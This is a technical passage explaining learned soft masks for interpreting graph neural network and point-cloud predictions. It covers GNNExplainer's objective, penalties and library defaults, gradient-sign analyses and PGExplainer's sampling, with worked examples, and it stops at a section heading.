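# Learned soft masks as explanations for models of graphs and point clouds

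## What is a learned mask?

A learned mask assigns each part of an input a number between 0 and 1 to separate the parts a trained machine-learning model needs for a prediction from those it doesn't. An optimisation procedure chooses the numbers so that the model still makes the prediction when the parts with low numbers lose their influence. Researchers use these masks to explain individual predictions, such as why a network classed a molecule (a graph) as toxic or a laser scan (a point cloud) as a chair.

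### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect pairs of them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds; in a payment network, the nodes are accounts and the edges are transfers. Each node usually carries a list of numbers, its node features, such as the charge of an atom. The nodes have no natural order. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) gives the example of solubility, which stays the same however we number the atoms of a molecule. A model that predicts solubility should therefore give the same answer for every numbering.

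A graph neural network (GNN) meets this demand by message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) put the scheme into its usual form and fitted at least eight earlier models into it. Each layer of the network performs three steps:

- Message: for every edge, the network computes a message from the current representations of the two nodes (lists of numbers, at first just their features) and from any features of the edge.
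- Aggregate: every node combines its incoming messages by an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum, a mean or a maximum.
- Update: every node computes a new representation from its old one and the combined message.

For a node $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$, layer $l$ therefore computes

$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}\Big(h_v^{(l-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}\big\{\mathrm{MSG}(h_u^{(l-1)}, h_v^{(l-1)}, e_{uv}) : u \in N(v)\big\}\Big)$$

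where $h$ stands for a representation and $e_{uv}$ for the features of an edge. The last representation of a node yields a prediction about that node. For a prediction about the whole graph, the network first pools the representations of all nodes.

After one layer, a node's representation depends on the node itself and its neighbours. After two layers it also depends on the neighbours' neighbours, because their information reached the neighbours one layer earlier. After $L$ layers it depends only on the nodes and edges within $L$ steps, which form the node's computation graph. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the best-known masking method for graphs, starts from the fact that the computation graph and its features fully determine the prediction, so an explanation can leave out the rest of the graph. In a social network with millions of members, a two-layer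 GNN's prediction about one person depends only on that person, their friends and their friends' friends.

The same edge can appear several times in a computation graph. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, trace a two-layer network in which the edge from node 40 to node 27 affects the prediction for node 27 by two routes. In the first layer, the edge carries a message that node 27 then passes on to itself, and in the last layer it carries another message. He and Mishne (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, define the computation graph with a separate copy of each edge for each layer. A mask can have one value per edge or a separate value for each edge in each layer.

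### Point clouds

A point cloud is an unordered set of points in space, the typical output of a LiDAR scanner. Each point has coordinates and sometimes other features, such as colour or the direction the surface faces. No edges connect the points. PointNet, an early network for such data, processes each point separately and then combines the results with an operation that ignores their order.

Many later models first turn the cloud into a graph, with points as nodes and edges between neighbouring points. The survey *Unsupervised Point Cloud Representation Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes this family. A common rule joins each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The network in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) also uses message passing. It computes a message for each edge from the point's own position and the offset to its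 neighbour, then takes the maximum over each point's edges.

Unlike a chemical bond, which is part of the data, an edge between two scanned points is a by-product of the model's design. Wang and colleagues rebuild the graph at every layer, joining points whose current representations are similar. Points on the two wings of an aeroplane can therefore become neighbours, however far apart they are. Information can then cross the whole cloud within a few layers, so the computation graph no longer confines an explanation to a small neighbourhood. Removing one point can also change which of the remaining points are neighbours.

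### Soft masks, hard masks and the common recipe

Learned masks mostly serve as post-hoc explanations, computed for a model that is already trained and stays fixed. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) contrasts such explanations with models that people can read directly, such as decision trees. According to *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), most explanation methods for GNNs are post-hoc and explain one prediction at a time, and GNNExplainer is still among the most popular.

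An element is any part of the input that a mask can suppress: an edge, a node, a node feature or a point. A hard mask gives every element the value 0 (dropped) or 1 (kept). A soft mask also allows values in between, which scale how much of each element the model receives. An edge's mask value usually multiplies the edge's weight, and a feature's mask value multiplies the feature's value. Applying a threshold turns a soft mask into a hard one.

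Multiplying by zero does not always remove an element. Zero is a valid value for an atom's charge, and a point whose coordinates all become zero moves to the origin. Some methods therefore replace what they suppress with another value. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) sets a dropped feature to its average over the dataset, and removes a node by disconnecting it from the graph. Soft values add another problem, since an edge at 0.4 of its strength may resemble nothing in the training data. Yuan and colleagues warn that such intermediate values can add new meaning or noise to the graph.

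Most learned masks come from some version of one formula. For an input $x$ with $d$ elements and a trained model $f$, find the mask that solves

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^d}\ D\big(f(x),\, f(x_m)\big) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i$$

Here $x_m$ is the input after masking, and $D$ is a loss that grows as the prediction on the masked input moves away from the original prediction. The sum is the size penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the objective for every unit of mask kept. Both terms are needed because a mask that keeps everything minimizes $D$ but explains nothing, while an empty mask minimizes the penalty.

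*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places 26 explanation methods in one framework and shows that several choose a set of elements by weighing its value against its size in this way. An exact solution may require trying all $2^d$ hard masks. Soft masks avoid that search because a small change in a mask value produces a small change in the loss, so gradient descent can optimize the mask. For graphs, He and Mishne note that popular implementations add an entropy penalty to push the soft mask towards a hard one. The penalty is largest for mask values of 0.5 and zero for values of 0 and 1.

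There are two main ways to obtain a mask's values. One is to fit them as free parameters to a single prediction, which gives a per-instance mask. The other is to train a second network, called a mask generator, on many inputs so that it can output a mask for any of them.

### A graph with five edges

Suppose a two-layer GNN flags bank accounts for fraud. Account T received money from A, B and C; A had received money from D, and B from E. These payments are the graph's five edges: D→A, A→T, E→B, B→T and C→T. Each account starts with one number. D and E, which have a record of fraud, start at 4, T starts at −2, and A, B and C start at 0. In each layer, the GNN updates every account's number by adding the numbers of the accounts that paid it, each multiplied by the mask value of the connecting edge. T's final number is its score $s$, and the model's probability of fraud is $1/(1+e^{-s})$.

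On the full graph, A and B each reach 4 after the first layer, while T stays at −2. In the second layer, T adds 4 from A, 4 from B and 0 from C, and ends at 6. The model therefore gives T a fraud probability of 0.998 and flags it. The table lists scores for this full mask and four others. The loss $D$ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of fraud under the mask, and $\lambda$ is 0.1.

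| Mask | Score of T | Probability of fraud | Loss $D$ | Size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five edges at 1 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 5 | 0.502 |
| All but C→T | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 4 | 0.402 |
| Only D→A and A→T | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2 | 0.327 |
| Only A→T and B→T | −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 2 | 2.327 |
| All five edges at 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 2.5 | 0.943 |

Dropping C→T does not raise the loss, since C had nothing to pass on. Dropping the whole route from E as well raises the loss by about 0.12 but lowers the size penalty by 0.2, so the mask with two edges has the lower total. At $\lambda = 0.05$ the size penalty falls by only 0.1, and the mask with four edges has the lower total, 0.202 against 0.227. The size of an explanation thus depends partly on $\lambda$, which the user sets. Keeping only the two edges nearest to T fails completely, because D and E are then cut off. The soft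 mask at 0.5 removes no edges, but it halves the signal on two edges in a row, so only a quarter of what D and E send reaches T, and the model is left undecided.

The formula gives the route from E through B the same score as the route from D through A. Five edges allow only 32 hard masks, so we can check them all, but a hundred edges allow more than $10^{30}$.

The edges D→A and A→T form a sufficient set, meaning that the model makes the same prediction when it receives only the elements in that set. An element is necessary if removing it from the full input changes the prediction. No edge in this graph is necessary, because removing any single edge leaves at least one route intact and the model still flags T.

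Two other common edge scores, gradients and attention weights, need no fitted mask. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in one edge's weight, and it can be close to zero where the model is already confident. For example, the gradient of the fraud probability with respect to the weight of D→A is only about 0.01, although deleting that edge lowers the probability from 0.998 to 0.881. An attention weight is a factor that some GNNs compute for each edge in every ordinary prediction. It shows how the model scaled a message, but not what would happen if the message were missing. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) argue in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking* that a low score of either kind does not guarantee that the model ignores the edge. Removing the edge completely does guarantee this, but a soft mask value of 0.1 does not,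 since a tenth of the message still gets through.

### From images to graphs

Fong and Vedaldi (2017) developed the method on photographs in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. They fitted a mask with values between 0 and 1 to a single image and replaced pixels with low mask values by a blur, a constant colour or noise. They posed the problem in two forms. In the "deletion game", the goal is to find the smallest region whose removal makes the classifier's score drop sharply. In the "preservation game", it is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high on its own. The preservation game minimises $\lambda \sum_i m_i$ minus the class score, which is the formula above with a different loss.

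Most of Fong and Vedaldi's published masks come from the deletion game, with 300 steps of gradient descent per image. The optimiser sometimes failed to hide the object. In one case it drew sharp, unnatural shapes into the sky and left the pole it should have deleted, because those shapes were enough to disrupt the classifier's prediction. To counter this, they used coarse masks, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and shifted the image randomly by small amounts.

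Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, thought that fitting each image separately was slow and tied the mask too closely to that image. They trained a second network on 250,000 images to output the mask in a single pass, at more than a hundred images per second. Their loss combines both games by requiring that the kept region suffice for the classification and that the rest of the image not suffice. They called the trouble with replacements "introduced evidence". For example, the classifier may take a region painted green for grass, which raises the probability of animals that often stand on grass, such as giraffes. To address this, they varied the replacement at random during training so that the mask network could not learn to rely on any one replacement.

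These methods do not apply directly to graphs. Yuan and colleagues point out that graphs, unlike images, cannot be resized to a common number of nodes and edges. They also note that an edge is either present or absent, so a soft value already differs from the input the model expects. GNNExplainer nevertheless applied the per-instance approach to edges and node features in 2019. PGExplainer and GraphMask, which use trained generators, followed in 2020.

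## How does GNNExplainer fit a mask to one prediction?

GNNExplainer attaches one adjustable number to every edge in a prediction's computation graph. It starts these numbers at random values and improves them by gradient descent while the trained GNN stays fixed. It starts over with new random values for each prediction. Ying and colleagues derived the loss from information theory, but they used several approximations that change what it measures.

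### From mutual information to a loss

A GNN gives each class a probability, so the label $Y$ of a node is a random variable. Ying and colleagues look for a small subgraph $G_S$ of the computation graph that shares as much information with $Y$ as possible:

$$\max_{G_S}\ MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

Here $MI$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. A limit $K_M$ on the size of $G_S$ rules out keeping the whole graph. Since the model is fixed, $H(Y)$ is the same for every subgraph, and the maximum lies where the conditional entropy is smallest:

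$$H(Y \mid G = G_S) = -\sum_{c} P(Y=c \mid G_S)\,\log P(Y=c \mid G_S)$$

The best subgraph is therefore the one that leaves the model most certain.

Since a graph with $|E|$ edges has too many subgraphs to try one by one, GNNExplainer replaces the choice of one subgraph by a probability distribution in which each edge $e$ appears with its own probability $m_e$, independently of the others:

$$P(G_S) = \prod_{e \in G_S} m_e \prod_{e \notin G_S} (1 - m_e)$$

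This is a mean-field approximation. It reduces the search to $|E|$ numbers between 0 and 1, but it cannot make the inclusion of one edge depend on another. In the bank graph of the previous section, the edge D→A is useless without A→T, but if both have probability 0.5, they appear together only a quarter of the time.

The aim is now to minimise the average conditional entropy over random subgraphs. Estimating that average would take many runs of the model, so Ying and colleagues run it once on the average graph, in which each edge has its probability as its weight:

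$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid G = G_S)\big] \quad\longrightarrow\quad H\big(Y \mid G = \mathbb{E}[G_S]\big)$$

GNNExplainer replaces the average of its objective over random subgraphs with the objective's value at the average subgraph, and the paper justifies this by Jensen's inequality. Assuming convexity, it calls the new objective an upper bound on the old one. For a convex function, however, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound, so a low value of the new objective does not guarantee a low average. The paper also acknowledges that the convexity assumption does not hold for neural networks, but reports that, with regularisation, the search often ended in local minima that gave good explanations.

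The bank graph shows how large the gap can be. With all five edges at 0.5, the average graph had a loss $D$ of 0.69. If we instead sample hard subgraphs, keeping each edge with probability 0.5, there is a 9/16 chance that neither route from a fraudulent account is intact, which gives a loss of 2.13. There is a 6/16 chance that one route is intact, which gives a loss of 0.13, and a 1/16 chance that both are, which gives a loss near zero. The average loss is 1.24, almost twice the loss on the average graph.

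One more change brings the objective to the form that programs use. Low entropy means that the model is certain, but not of which class. Keeping only D→A and A→T gives a fraud probability of 0.881, and keeping only A→T and B→T gives 0.119. Both have an entropy of 0.365, although the second subgraph reverses the prediction. For users who want to know why the model predicts a certain class, Ying and colleagues therefore replace the entropy by the cross-entropy with that class:

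$$\min_{M}\ -\log P\big(Y = \hat{y} \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M)\big)$$

$A_c$ is the adjacency matrix of the computation graph, with a 1 for every edge and a 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. $M$ holds the adjustable numbers. The sigmoid function $\sigma(M) = 1/(1+e^{-M})$ turns each of them into a mask value between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can adjust $M$ without any limits on its entries. The label $\hat{y}$ is normally the class that the model predicted. In effect, this is Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game with graph edges instead of image pixels.

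### The size and entropy penalties

GNNExplainer adds the size penalty and the entropy penalty to this loss. Writing $m = \sigma(M)$, the full objective for edges is

$$-\log P(\hat{y} \mid m) + \lambda \sum_{e} m_e + \frac{\beta}{|E|}\sum_{e} \big[-m_e \log m_e - (1-m_e)\log(1-m_e)\big]$$

The entropy in the last term belongs to the mask, not to the prediction. It measures how undecided the mask is about each edge.

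He, Rafiey and colleagues, in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, worked out how each penalty moves a mask value. The size penalty has the derivative $\lambda$ at every value, so it pushes all edges down equally hard. The entropy penalty has the derivative

$$-\frac{\beta}{|E|}\,\log\frac{m_e}{1-m_e} = -\frac{\beta M_e}{|E|}$$

which is zero at $m_e = 0.5$. Above 0.5, this term pushes the value up, and below 0.5 it pushes it down. Mask values start around 0.5, so on average the entropy penalty has no effect at first. The first step then follows the prediction loss and the size penalty. If their combined derivative has the same sign for all mask values, He and colleagues conclude, the entropy penalty merely speeds up the movement towards 0 or 1.

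That conclusion holds on average over random starts. A single edge's mask value rarely starts at exactly 0.5, and if the edge has little influence on the prediction, its starting value can determine its final value. For an edge with no influence, only the two penalties act, and together they raise its mask value whenever $M_e > \lambda |E| / \beta$. In a graph with 12 edges, with the common settings $\lambda = 0.005$ and $\beta = 1$, the threshold is $M_e = 0.06$, a mask value of 0.515.

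### An example with three edges

Take a single linear layer in which three edges contribute +2, +1 and −1 to the logit, the number that the model passes through a sigmoid to get a probability. With all three edges in place, the logit is 2 and the probability of the predicted class is 0.881. Leaving out the entropy penalty, the objective is

$$-\log \sigma(2m_1 + m_2 - m_3) + \lambda(m_1 + m_2 + m_3)$$

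Let $p$ be the probability under the mask. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the three mask values are $\lambda - 2(1-p)$, $\lambda - (1-p)$ and $\lambda + (1-p)$. The third is always positive, so the best $m_3$ is 0 for any size penalty. Increasing either of the other two mask values lowers the loss as long as that edge's contribution times $(1-p)$ exceeds $\lambda$.

| $\lambda$ | $m_1$ (+2) | $m_2$ (+1) | $m_3$ (−1) | Probability under the mask |
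|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.953 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.881 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0.850 |

At $\lambda = 0.1$, the mask value of the edge contributing +1 rises until $1-p$ falls to 0.1, at a logit of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, of which the first edge supplies 2. At $\lambda = 0.3$, even the first edge's mask value stays below 1, because $2(1-p)$ equals 0.3 at a logit of about 1.73.

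The second edge gets a mask value of 1, 0.20 or 0 depending on $\lambda$, which the user chooses. This value is also a poor measure of the edge's share of the logit, because at $\lambda = 0.005$ the edge gets the same 1 as an edge that contributes twice as much. Adding the entropy penalty with $\beta = 1$ removes the intermediate value. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the second edge then ends near 0 or near 1, depending on its initial value, and 0 gives the lower total loss.

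An edge that contributes nothing has the derivative $\lambda$, so its best mask value is also 0. This is the same value as for the third edge, which counts against the prediction, so the mask doesn't show the difference between them. Dropping the third edge also raises the model's confidence from 0.881 on the full graph to 0.953. The cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability of the chosen class rises, even above its original value.

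### The feature mask

GNNExplainer learns a mask for node features along with the edge mask. In the original method, this mask has one value per feature, which all nodes in the subgraph share, so it can single out account age as a feature but not the age of account A in particular.

Multiplying features by their mask values would miss some that matter. Suppose a fraud model reads a feature that is 1 for accounts with a verified identity and 0 for the rest, and flags account T partly because its value is 0. Zero times any mask value is still zero, so the prediction never changes and the feature seems irrelevant. Ying and colleagues avoid this by mixing the real features with sampled replacements:

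$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F$$

Here $X_S$ holds the features of the nodes in the subgraph, $F$ is the feature mask, and $Z$ is a random draw from the values that occur in the data. A mask value of 1 keeps the real feature, and 0 replaces it with the value in $Z$. When the draw for T is 1, a low mask value makes T look verified and the fraud probability falls, so gradient descent raises the mask value. Repeating the draw averages over many replacements. Gradients can still reach $F$ because the randomness is all in $Z$ and $F$ enters only through addition and multiplication, which is known as the reparametrisation trick. GNNExplainer also limits the number of kept features to $K_F$, which was 5 in all the paper's experiments.

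### From mask values to a subgraph

A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so every edge keeps some weight, and GNNExplainer needs a threshold to produce a subgraph. Ying and colleagues use the highest threshold that leaves a subgraph of at least size $K_M$, and include all edges that tie. They then keep the connected component that contains the explained node. Explanations of node predictions tend to be connected anyway, because a message on a disconnected edge cannot reach that node. In graph classification, the model pools all nodes, so the remaining edges can form several separate components, and they keep the largest.

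On synthetic graphs, the GNNExplainer paper set $K_M$ to the size of the planted pattern, so the threshold relied on part of the correct answer. On real data, it set $K_M$ to 10. In the three-edge example with $\lambda = 0.3$, the second and third edges tie at 0, so asking for two edges would return all three, including the one that counts against the prediction. In practice, small differences left over from the optimisation would break the tie.

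Ying and colleagues also combine explanations of single nodes into a prototype for a class. They pick the node whose representation is closest to the class average, match the other nodes' explanations to that node's, and take the median weight of each edge. Matching two graphs is difficult in general, but it is easier here because the explanations are small.

### Settings in current libraries

Most users run GNNExplainer from a software library. The open-source GNN libraries PyTorch Geometric, DGL and DIG each have their own version. The table compares their default settings with those Ying and colleagues reported.

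| Setting | Ying and colleagues | PyTorch Geometric | DGL | DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 100 to 300 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Learning rate (Adam) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Size penalty on edges | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Entropy penalty on edges | used, value not given | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Masked features move towards | sampled values | zero | zero | zero, if masked at all |
| Hard mask | threshold set by $K_M$ | optional | none | drops 70% of edges |

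All three libraries multiply features by the mask instead of sampling replacement values, which brings back the problem with zeros. DIG leaves the feature mask off by default and labels it "Not recommended". The libraries also omit the penalty based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix that captures differences between connected nodes. Ying and colleagues gave this penalty a weight of 0.5. According to PyTorch Geometric's documentation, users should adapt the size penalty to the average number of edges per node in their data.

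The number of steps matters as much as the penalties. Adam, the optimiser in all these versions, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a parameter whose gradient keeps its sign moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whether the gradient is large or small. At the library defaults, such a parameter moves by about 1 over the whole run, which takes a mask value from 0.5 to about 0.73 or 0.27. The three-edge example would end near (0.73, 0.73, 0.27), far from its optimum of (1, 1, 0). At the learning rate of 0.001 that Ying and colleagues report, 300 steps would take a value from 0.5 only to about 0.57. The order of the edges can still be right, but the values depend on the length of the run.

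Two worked examples in the DGL documentation fit this account. Their printed feature masks have values between 0.23 and 0.31, about what we would expect if the size penalty had lowered them steadily for 100 steps.

In one of these examples, the entropy penalty also pushes edges that have no influence toward high or low mask values. The example explains a one-layer model's prediction for a paper in Cora, a citation network. The extracted subgraph has four nodes and 12 edges, one in each direction between every pair. Only the three edges that lead into the explained node can affect the prediction, but in the printed mask seven edges have values above 0.8 and five have values below 0.15. At least four of the seven high values therefore belong to edges that could not have changed the prediction, although the documentation describes mask values as "The higher, the more important". The calculation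 above explains these high values. In a graph of 12 edges, the mask value of an edge without influence rises if it starts above 0.515, and a little under half of such edges start there.

PyTorch Geometric prevents the extreme case by excluding, after the first step, every edge whose gradient from the prediction loss is exactly zero. But an edge with a tiny influence stays in, and its initial mask value can still decide its final one. In DIG, the entropy penalty is a thousand times weaker, so the size penalty pulls such edges down. The initial value also matters less in larger graphs, because the entropy penalty is an average over edges while the size penalty is a sum, and because the libraries start mask values closer to 0.5 in larger graphs.

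In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) ran the PyTorch Geometric version of GNNExplainer five times per graph, with 100 steps per run. Runs on the same graph often ranked the edges quite differently. In a separate pilot with up to 1,600 steps, they could not certify that the ranking had settled at any number of steps.

In *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini (2021) changed the model to make masks easier to fit. During training, they repeatedly picked a random node, fitted a mask to it for a few steps, and adapted a copy of the model's parameters to that mask. They then updated the original model using the adapted copy's classification loss. On two datasets, GNNExplainer's loss started and ended lower for models trained this way. The method is useful only if the model can still be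 retrained.

### Scaling an edge or scaling its message

The formula $A_c \odot \sigma(M)$ scales entries of the adjacency matrix before the GNN uses the matrix. As Di Mauro and colleagues point out, PyTorch Geometric instead scales the messages, after the model has computed each message's weight. The difference matters when that weight depends on the other edges. For example, if a node averages messages from three neighbours, each message has a weight of 1/3. Deleting two of the edges raises the remaining message's weight to 1, whereas scaling the two messages to zero leaves it at 1/3.

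Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two operations give the same result when every layer adds up its messages with weights that do not depend on which edges exist. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) meets this condition. The graph convolutional network (GCN) breaks it by dividing by the number of neighbours, and GATv2 breaks it by requiring the attention weights of a node's incoming edges to sum to 1. On a small graph with untrained models, the largest difference in the logit between the two operations was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2.

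They also fitted GNNExplainer masks of both types to GCN and GATv2 models, in 11 combinations of dataset and architecture. For each mask, they removed the highest-ranked edges by each operation and measured how far the logit fell. If each type of mask found the edges that matter for its own operation, it should cause the larger fall under that operation, but this happened in only four of the 11 combinations. Repeated runs disagreed, so the experiment is better evidence about these particular masks than about the two types in general. A PyTorch Geometric mask on a GCN still concerns the effect of weakening messages, not of removing those edges from the graph.

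### The mask follows the sign of the gradient

In the three-edge example with a small penalty, the mask kept the edges that contributed positively and dropped the one that contributed negatively. He et al. proved that this pattern holds more widely. They assume a two-class GNN that sums its messages and has no bias terms, where $\sigma(z)$ is the probability of the predicted class.

Their Proposition 4.1 covers a network with one linear layer. Its logit is a sum with one term per neighbour:

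$$z = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_u} \cdot x_u$$

where $x_u$ holds the features of neighbour $u$. Keeping an edge keeps its term. The loss falls as $z$ rises, so the best subgraph contains exactly the edges with positive terms. In this setting, the term of an edge equals the derivative of $z$ with respect to its mask value, so one gradient computation finds the same edges as the whole optimisation.

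Proposition 4.2 drops the restriction to one linear layer but requires $\partial z / \partial m_e$ to keep the same sign for every value of $m_e$ between 0 and 1. If the derivative is positive throughout, the best value for that edge is 1, because the logit rises with $m_e$ and the probability of the predicted class rises with the logit. If the derivative is negative throughout, the logit and the probability both fall as $m_e$ rises, so the best value is 0.

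The condition can fail even in a linear model. If the two directions of an undirected edge share one mask value, the mask multiplies a message twice when it crosses the edge and comes back. Suppose the logit is $3m^2 - 2m$. Its derivative, $6m - 2$, is negative below $m = 1/3$ and positive above. The best mask value is 1, but gradient descent from a start below 1/3 moves to 0. Giving each layer its own copy of the edge removes the problem in linear networks, because each copy multiplies a message only once. He et al. show that the gradient for such a copy then equals the change in the logit from deleting it.

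The size penalty also complicates the sign rule, because the derivative that must keep its sign now includes $\lambda$. In the bank graph, all four edges on the two routes from fraudulent accounts have positive gradients, so the sign rule keeps all four. The penalised loss also keeps them at the default $\lambda = 0.005$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, with the other edges held at 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to D→A is −0.38 when D→A is at 0 and +0.09 when it is at 1, and the best value is about 0.42. If all edges can change together, keeping one route gives a lower loss than keeping both, as the table in the previous section showed. He and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is limited because it takes one edge at a time and can miss dependencies between edges.

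### How often the conditions hold

He et al. compared GNNExplainer with Positive Gradients, a simple rule that gives an edge 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional and, if neither mask has negative values, 0 when they share no edges.

Their first test meets the conditions of Proposition 4.1 exactly. Each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest are grey, and a one-layer linear GNN learns whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The average similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients was 0.998. Because they switched off the entropy penalty and raised the learning rate to 0.5 to make the mask converge, this result confirms the theory about the optimum but doesn't show how GNNExplainer behaves with its default settings.

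A second test, on random graphs of 1,000 nodes, found a similarity of 0.85 for a four-layer GNN that predicts the number of steps from a node to the nearest infected node. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a mask with the same value on every edge would also score 0.85 if 72% of the edges had positive gradients. With a learning rate of 0.003 and 100 steps, the masks also could move only slightly from their starting values.

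He and colleagues then trained GCN, GAT (a GNN with attention weights) and GIN models with one to five layers on five datasets for node classification and three for graph classification. For one paper in Cora and a two-layer GCN, the similarity was 0.957. To check the condition of Proposition 4.2 directly, they lowered the weight of each edge from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and recorded whether its gradient changed sign:

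- In node classification, only a small percentage of edges changed sign, with slight increases as the networks became more nonlinear.
- In graph classification, almost all edges changed sign somewhere between 0 and 1.

The paper says that the condition holds "surprisingly often in practice", but its experiment supports this only for node classification. For graph classification, He and colleagues offer a different reason why the masks still resemble Positive Gradients. The penalties drive values towards 0 or 1, so GNNExplainer may still keep edges with a positive gradient at full strength and drop those with a negative one. The GAT models with four and five layers also performed at chance on Graph-SST2, a dataset of sentences turned into graphs, so agreement between two explanation methods on these models means little.

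A mask that follows only the sign of a gradient discards its size. According to He and colleagues, this may be why plain gradients outperform GNNExplainer on some real datasets.

### Changing the target label

When there are only two classes, an edge with a negative gradient for one has a positive gradient for the other. He et al. use this to find evidence against a prediction by running GNNExplainer again with the other class as its target. In the three-edge example, the loss becomes $-\log \sigma(-2m_1 - m_2 + m_3)$ plus the size penalty. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the best mask is now (0, 0, 1), and subtracting it from the original mask gives (1, 1, −1). An edge without influence gets 0 in both runs, so its difference is also 0. The difference therefore separates evidence against the prediction from irrelevant edges, which a single mask cannot do.

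The difference between the two masks still does not recover how much each edge contributes. The contributions were +2, +1 and −1, but the difference gives the first two the same value. Cosine similarity can be high despite this error. For example, (1, 1, −1) and (2, 1, −1) have a similarity of 0.94. In the test with red and blue nodes, the difference had a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. That test could not have revealed the loss of sizes, because all red neighbours have the same features there, and so do all blue ones, which leaves the model no basis for weighing one red neighbour more than another.

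With three or more classes, no label has a single opposite. He and colleagues added green nodes to the task and found that the gradients for "red" no longer gave negative values to edges from other colours, because the model could learn separate positive evidence for each class. A mask for "green" then shows what supports green, which need not count against red. DIG fits one mask per class by default, so users can compare them.

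The choice of label also matters when the model is wrong. Ying and colleagues use the predicted label to explain why the model gave its answer, and the true label to ask what would lead it to the desired answer. PyTorch Geometric similarly lets users explain either the "model" or the "phenomenon" in the data. Suppose a two-class model wrongly flags an honest account as fraudulent. A mask fitted to the predicted label highlights the payments that raise the fraud score, while one fitted to the true label highlights those that lower it.

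## How does a trained generator produce masks for many inputs?

GNNExplainer fits a separate mask for each prediction. A mask generator is instead a small network trained once, by gradient descent, over many predictions. It computes each edge's mask value from what the trained GNN has computed about that edge.

### Sampling masks from edge probabilities

*Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng et al., 2020) introduced PGExplainer, which masks edges but not node features. PGExplainer keeps GNNExplainer's mutual-information objective and its assumption that edges are independent. Each edge $(i,j)$ is a Bernoulli variable, included in the explanation with probability $\theta_{ij}$. PGExplainer draws random masks, runs the model on each, and averages the loss, rather than running the model once on the average graph.

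A coin flip has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in $\theta_{ij}$ usually leaves the outcome as it was. PGExplainer therefore draws from a smooth substitute, the binary concrete distribution:

$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)$$

The edge's score $\omega_{ij} = \log\frac{\theta_{ij}}{1-\theta_{ij}}$ is the log-odds of its probability $\theta_{ij}$ and can take any real value. All the randomness is in $\epsilon$, so gradients can reach $\omega_{ij}$, as they reach GNNExplainer's feature mask. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the values come to 0 and 1. The table shows three draws for one edge with $\omega = 1$, a probability of 0.731.

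| Draw $\epsilon$ | Mask value at $\tau = 5$ | Mask value at $\tau = 2$ | Mask value at $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The value exceeds 0.5 whenever $\epsilon$ is above 0.269, which happens with probability 0.731 at every temperature. Lowering the temperature moves the values towards 0 or 1, and in the limit they become the coin flip. But the gradient with respect to $\omega$ is $\hat{e}(1-\hat{e})/\tau$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, this is 0.12 for $\tau = 2$ and only 0.0005 for $\tau = 0.1$. Luo and colleagues found that fairly high temperatures work well, and they lower $\tau$ from 5 to 2 during training.

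As a result, the model almost never receives a hard mask during training. For the edge in the table, about 96% of the values at $\tau = 2$ lie between 0.1 and 0.9. At $\tau = 5$, an edge with probability 0.5 gets a value between 0.445 and 0.555 half the time. Early in training, the sampled graphs are therefore fairly close to GNNExplainer's average graph.

### The network that scores edges

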